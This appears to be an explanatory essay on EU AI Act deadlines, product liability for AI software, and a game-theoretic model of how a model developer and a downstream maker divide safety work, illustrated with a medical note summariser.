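The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late and national authorities had not set up the bodies and procedures for assessing products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers separated these changes from a larger package so that they could finish them before the August deadline.

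The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment software. They apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. The postponement covers the provider's tests, the deployer's duties and the supplier agreement. Model developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 were already in force.

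A company might wait for the European standards before testing because it can hardly prove that it has tested enough until they define what is enough. It might also pay for tests in 2026 and have to repeat them when the standards appear. But the maker can count missing allergies without a European standard, and patients face the same risk in the meantime.

Other laws still apply. A summariser that counts as a medical device needs evidence of its safety and performance under medical device law, and an employer that uses biased hiring software can still break discrimination law. Until the AI Act's new dates, though, the companies have to settle by contract most of what the Act would have required between them. The hospital and the maker need to agree whether the maker will test before delivery, what it will measure, which records it will share and whether it will retest after a model change.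 The maker then needs matching promises from its model developer.

The maker could simply promise to meet the Act's testing requirements from the day of delivery. The hospital could then sue for breach of contract if the maker failed to meet them, though no regulator would enforce the promise. The contract should also settle who pays if the final standards require further tests in 2028. Otherwise the maker might withdraw the tool once the hospital depends on it.

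A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply will generally come under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A company could therefore delay or avoid the duties by launching early and changing little. A buyer that signs a five-year contract in 2027 cannot be sure that the Act will fill gaps in the contract before it ends.

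### The revised Product Liability Directive

A separate law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into their national law. It makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and some other losses that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

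The directive counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The company that makes the summariser is therefore a manufacturer. The model developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if its model was defective and made the summariser defective. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable if the software makes that product defective.

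Suppose the summariser leaves out a penicillin allergy, the patient is badly hurt, and a court sets the damages at €500,000. No contract can limit or exclude the liability that the maker or the developer owes the patient under the directive. They can still share the cost between themselves, within the limits of national contract law:

| Term in the companies' contract | Against the injured patient | Between the companies |
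| --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty disclaimer | No effect | Can prevent a claim that the model broke a promise of accuracy |
| Liability cap | No effect | Can limit what one company recovers from the other |
| Indemnity | No effect | Can make one company repay the other |
| Agreement not to pursue a small software supplier | No effect | Can leave the whole loss with the company that built in the software |

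If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full €500,000 from either. The developer might pay and then use an indemnity to recover the money from the maker. If the maker had only €50,000, the developer would bear the other €450,000. This risk gives a developer more reason to ask whether its small customers have tested their products.

The developer would have a good defence if the fault lay in the summariser's design, for instance if the maker's software cut off the end of long notes. It could also argue that the model was not defective because its terms prohibited clinical use. However, courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, so the ban might not help the developer much if it knew customers were ignoring it. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, as Blycha and colleagues note.

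Because the patient does not have to prove carelessness, a company cannot escape liability by showing that it never looked for the fault. Developers therefore have less reason to avoid testing in the hope of later calling a harm unforeseeable. A company that tested carefully can still have to pay compensation, so testing benefits it mainly by finding faults before they hurt anyone.

Test records may still matter in court. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's testing duties apply, a maker that skipped a required test could face this presumption. The Omnibus delays those duties, so patients will also have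 to wait longer to use the presumption in such cases.

The directive also covers a product that was safe when the hospital tested it in March but became defective after a software change in June. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect was caused by an update under their control, including one they allowed another company to supply. The summariser's maker therefore takes a considerable risk if it lets the model's developer replace the model without notice.

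The maker also cannot reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the doctor should have read the full notes. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, depending on national law and its contract with the hospital. A licence clause that leaves final decisions to doctors, like the one in the Alabama heart-screening case, would not protect the maker of a defective product against the patient's claim.

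The directive does not cover every harm that testing might prevent. A rejected job applicant cannot use it to claim for discrimination or lost earnings alone, and a business cannot use it to recover its own losses. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for a separate law that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI. An applicant in Mobley's position would have to rely on discrimination law, and an employer that bought biased software would have only the remedies in its contract.

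## A game-theoretic model of how two firms divide safety work

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on both model developers and the companies that build on their models, whereas developers' standard terms leave most of the responsibility with customers. This division matters because a company may do less safety work when it knows another company has to do more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this effect using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In its model, a weak safety rule for the customer alone can make the final product less safe than no rule. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*).

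In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the problem to food safety. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but put no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their checks.

### The two firms and their choices

One firm trains a general-purpose model and the other adapts it for a particular market. Laufer's own example of the second firm is a company that makes software to summarise doctors' notes, so "the developer" and "the maker" will do as names here. They move in this order:

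1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for each firm. Either floor can be zero.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety and performance, or withdraws.
4. The maker raises that level further, or withdraws.
5. The firms sell the product and split the revenue. If either has withdrawn, both earn nothing.

Each firm wants the highest profit and can work out how the other will respond. In the simplest version of the game, safety is the only thing they invest in:

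Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Maker's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| β₀ | Safety of the model when the developer has finished |
| β₁ | Safety of the finished product |
| r | Revenue from each unit of safety in the finished product |
| δ | Developer's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1 |
| c₀, c₁ | How expensive safety work is for the developer and for the maker |

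Because the costs are squared, a firm that does twice as much safety work pays four times as much.

The full version adds a variable for performance, α. A firm that contributes α of performance and β of safety pays aα² + 2kαβ + bβ², where a and b set the cost of each kind of work. If k is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive, as when a safety filter also blocks useful answers, and if k is negative, the two are cheaper to do together. Revenue is pα₁ + rβ₁, where α₁ is the finished product's performance and p is the revenue per unit of performance.

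The game builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), a model with no regulator in which the two firms bargain over revenue and then invest in performance.

### How a weak floor backfires

When there is no rule, the model can be solved by working backwards from the maker's decision. Each additional unit of safety brings the maker (1 − δ)r in revenue but costs more than the last. The maker stops after adding (1 − δ)r/2c₁, when the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from it.

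That amount doesn't depend on what the developer did, so each unit of the developer's work raises the final safety level by one unit. By the same reasoning, the developer stops at δr/2c₀. The finished product's safety is the sum of the two contributions.

Suppose the regulator sets a floor for the maker only, a small amount ε below that sum. The firms already exceed this floor, but the developer can do better by cutting its own work by 2ε. If the maker then added only its usual amount, the product would end up ε below the floor, so the maker has to add ε more than usual. The product is still ε less safe than it was without the floor.

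The developer loses δrε in revenue and saves 2δrε − 4c₀ε² in costs. Its profit therefore rises by δrε − 4c₀ε², which is positive when ε is less than δr/(4c₀). The maker earns less, but if ε is small it still makes a profit and stays in the market.

The developer will usually cut its safety work further. Once the maker is only just meeting the floor, it has to fill any gap the developer leaves, so further cuts don't reduce the developer's revenue. The developer stops cutting when it is doing no safety work, or when any further cut would make the maker withdraw.

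Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires in the simple game whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues extend the proof to safety and performance together. It holds if, for both firms, k is smaller than each of √(ab), ar/p and bp/r, which ensures that the firms would invest in both without a rule. (The theorem as printed puts the floor just below the developer's level, β₀, apparently a misprint for β₁.)

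A floor is "weak" here if it is no higher than the safety level the firms would have reached without it. A higher floor cannot reduce safety in this sense, because any product that reaches the market must meet it. A weak floor also cannot reduce safety if buyers pay nothing for safety, since the firms would have supplied none without the floor.

### Why floors on both firms can help both

Without regulation, neither firm considers the revenue that its safety work brings to the other, so both do less than would be best for them jointly. If the regulator sets the developer's minimum safety level ε above its unregulated level, and the finished product's minimum 2ε above its unregulated level, each firm does ε more safety work.

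The developer's revenue rises by 2δrε and its costs rise by δrε + c₀ε², so it gains δrε − c₀ε². The maker gains (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε². If ε is small enough, both firms gain and the product is safer.

In the full game, this proof also requires that k not be too far below zero. If improving safety and performance together is much cheaper than improving them separately, the market may already reward joint investment, and higher floors might raise safety without raising profits.

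### A worked example

Laufer and colleagues set c₀, c₁ and r to 1 and compare three cases: no rule, a floor of 0.49 on the maker alone, and floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the finished product. The table adds two other rules and gives each firm half the revenue in every case. The numbers are illustrative, and a safety level of 0.5 does not correspond to any rate of missed allergies.

| Rule | Developer adds | Maker adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Maker's profit |
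| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Maker only, floor 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Maker only, floor 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Developer only, floor 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| Both, floors 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Under the weak floor, the developer cuts its safety work from 0.25 to zero, while the maker increases its own by only 0.24. The maker's costs nearly quadruple, from 0.0625 to 0.2401, leaving it almost no profit.

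With these numbers, any safety floor for the developer between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces overall safety, by almost a quarter in the worst case. If the developer received only a fifth of the revenue, the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.5, and the largest loss would be about 10%. A developer that sells API access to a medical software company probably gets a small share of what hospitals pay, so the effect could be modest.

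Renegotiating the revenue split does not solve the problem. Suppose that after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49, the firms choose the split that maximises their combined profit. Laufer and colleagues calculate that the developer would take 87.75% of the revenue and do half the safety work. Safety would still be 0.49, and the maker would earn nothing. A real maker would be unlikely to accept that, but weak floors also backfired in simulations with fairer methods of bargaining.

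Floors on both firms double the safety level and raise each firm's profit by a third. The firms need a regulator to make these levels binding, because the maker would gain by breaking a promise to meet them. Once the developer has done its 0.5, the maker earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise, but 0.3125 if it adds only its usual 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than with no agreement. Because the developer can foresee this, it would not do the extra work under a voluntary agreement.

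The third row shows that, in this example, a strict floor on the maker alone produces exactly as much safety as floors on both firms. This qualifies Yildirim's advice, drawn from the research, that rules must be strict and cover model developers if products are to be truly safe. The two rules differ in who profits. When only the maker faces a floor, the developer does just enough safety work to keep the maker from withdrawing and takes all the gains. If the floor is set above 2, no division of the work is profitable, so there is no product.

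### One developer with several markets

Suppose a developer sells the same model to makers of hospital, legal and banking software, again with every cost and revenue figure set to 1 and an equal split. With no rule, Laufer and colleagues' formula for a developer with several customers implies that the developer reaches a safety level of 0.75 and each maker adds 0.25, so all three products reach 1.

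A regulator then sets a safety floor of 0.9 for the hospital product only. The developer now does best by cutting its own safety work to 0.5, which raises its profit from 0.9375 to 0.95. The hospital product's safety falls to 0.9. The makers of the legal and banking products still add only 0.25 each, so the weak rule for hospitals also lowers safety in these two unregulated markets by a quarter, to 0.75. A developer that could sell hospitals a separate version would not have to lower safety for everyone.

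### The cheapest preventer

An older principle in law and economics would put the burden on one party. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge the cost of the harm to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. If the summariser's maker can catch missing allergies for £5,000 and the developer would have to spend £50,000, the maker should pay when a missing allergy hurts someone, which gives it a reason to spend the £5,000.

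Laufer argues that debates should ask what each company needs to contribute and how a rule for one changes the behaviour of the others, rather than "which single actor is best positioned to prevent harm".

The formulas support him when both firms can do the work and costs rise steeply. Suppose safety work is three times as expensive for the developer as for the maker (c₀ = 3, c₁ = 1). Reaching a safety level of 1 costs 1 if the maker does all the work. The cost falls to its minimum, 0.75, if the developer does a quarter of the work and the maker does the rest. Leaving everything to the cheaper firm therefore costs a third more than necessary.

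But the objection applies more to a simple version of the principle than to the theory later developed from it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that both the injurer and the victim can help prevent. If injurers must pay only when they have been careless, and courts set the standard of care correctly, both have a reason to take proper care. The injurer meets the standard to avoid paying, and the victim is careful because nobody will compensate them for the accidents that still happen.

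Calabresi's preventer pays for harm, whereas the maker in the game has to reach a minimum level of safety. Suppose the maker instead paid damages of 0.1 for every unit by which its product fell short of some ideal level. It would then add 0.30 instead of 0.25, however much the developer had done. As long as the maker could still make a profit, the developer would have no reason to cut its own 0.25, and safety would rise from 0.50 to 0.55. In this example, charging the maker damages avoids the backfiring that the floor causes. This result depends on damages falling by the same amount with each unit of safety. If later improvements reduced damages by less than earlier ones, the developer might leave some of its work to the maker.

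When only one company can do a job, such as searching the original training data for errors, the principle and the game lead to largely the same conclusion.

### What applies to contracts

A contract can set a floor much as a regulator can. If the hospital requires the maker to show no more than two missing allergies in 500 summaries, the developer knows the maker must meet that standard and might do less to prevent omissions itself. A contract that requires the maker to check 500 summaries but sets no limit on omissions creates no floor. The check produces information, and the tool becomes safer only if someone acts on it. The game does not model testing separately, so it cannot predict how much either firm will test.

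The game also does not explain why developers' terms are so vague. With the numbers in the table and an equal split, a developer that could write and enforce any floor on the maker would choose 1.125, more than twice the level with no rule. That would raise the developer's profit to about 0.42 and leave the maker with no profit. In practice, developers ask customers to evaluate outputs but don't set a standard. Perhaps they cannot cheaply check whether thousands of customers have met one, or they mainly want protection from lawsuits, which the game leaves out.

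Laufer and colleagues note that their rules can be read as a more elaborate contract than a simple split of revenue. Two firms that could measure and enforce each other's safety work could therefore get the benefit of floors on both firms without a regulator. For the summariser, the developer might promise a maximum error rate on a shared set of medical texts, and the maker a maximum rate of missing allergies on the hospital's notes. Each would owe the other money if it fell short. But the developer would gain nothing from signing if it expected the maker to do the work anyway.

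### Assumptions and evidence

The backfiring result relies on the maker being able to replace the developer's safety work unit for unit. A fine-tuner can add filters and retrain a model, but it may not be able to find a flaw from the original training. If the maker could not meet its floor without the developer's help, the developer would have to keep doing safety work or lose the sale.

The game also assumes that the maker never makes the model less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can do this, citing experiments by Qi and colleagues. When the maker can undo the developer's safety work, checking the finished product is more valuable than the game implies.

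The game also leaves out competition, although a developer that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival if they noticed. The maker in the game knows exactly how safe the model is, but real customers see few of a developer's test results. The game also has a regulator that measures safety perfectly, and firms that always comply and care about harm to patients only if it reduces revenue.

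The evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations. One set of simulations covers 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits, but all of them solve the same equations and do not show how real companies behave. Laufer says the game does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use audits, taxes or liability.

OpenAI's dealings with the toymaker FoloToy are consistent with the model, since OpenAI made FoloToy responsible for keeping children safe and specified no test. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have done more if FoloToy had not had that duty. To find out whether developers cut back, researchers would need internal testing records from before and after a rule that applied only to customers, both from developers whose customers were covered and from similar developers that the rule did not affect.
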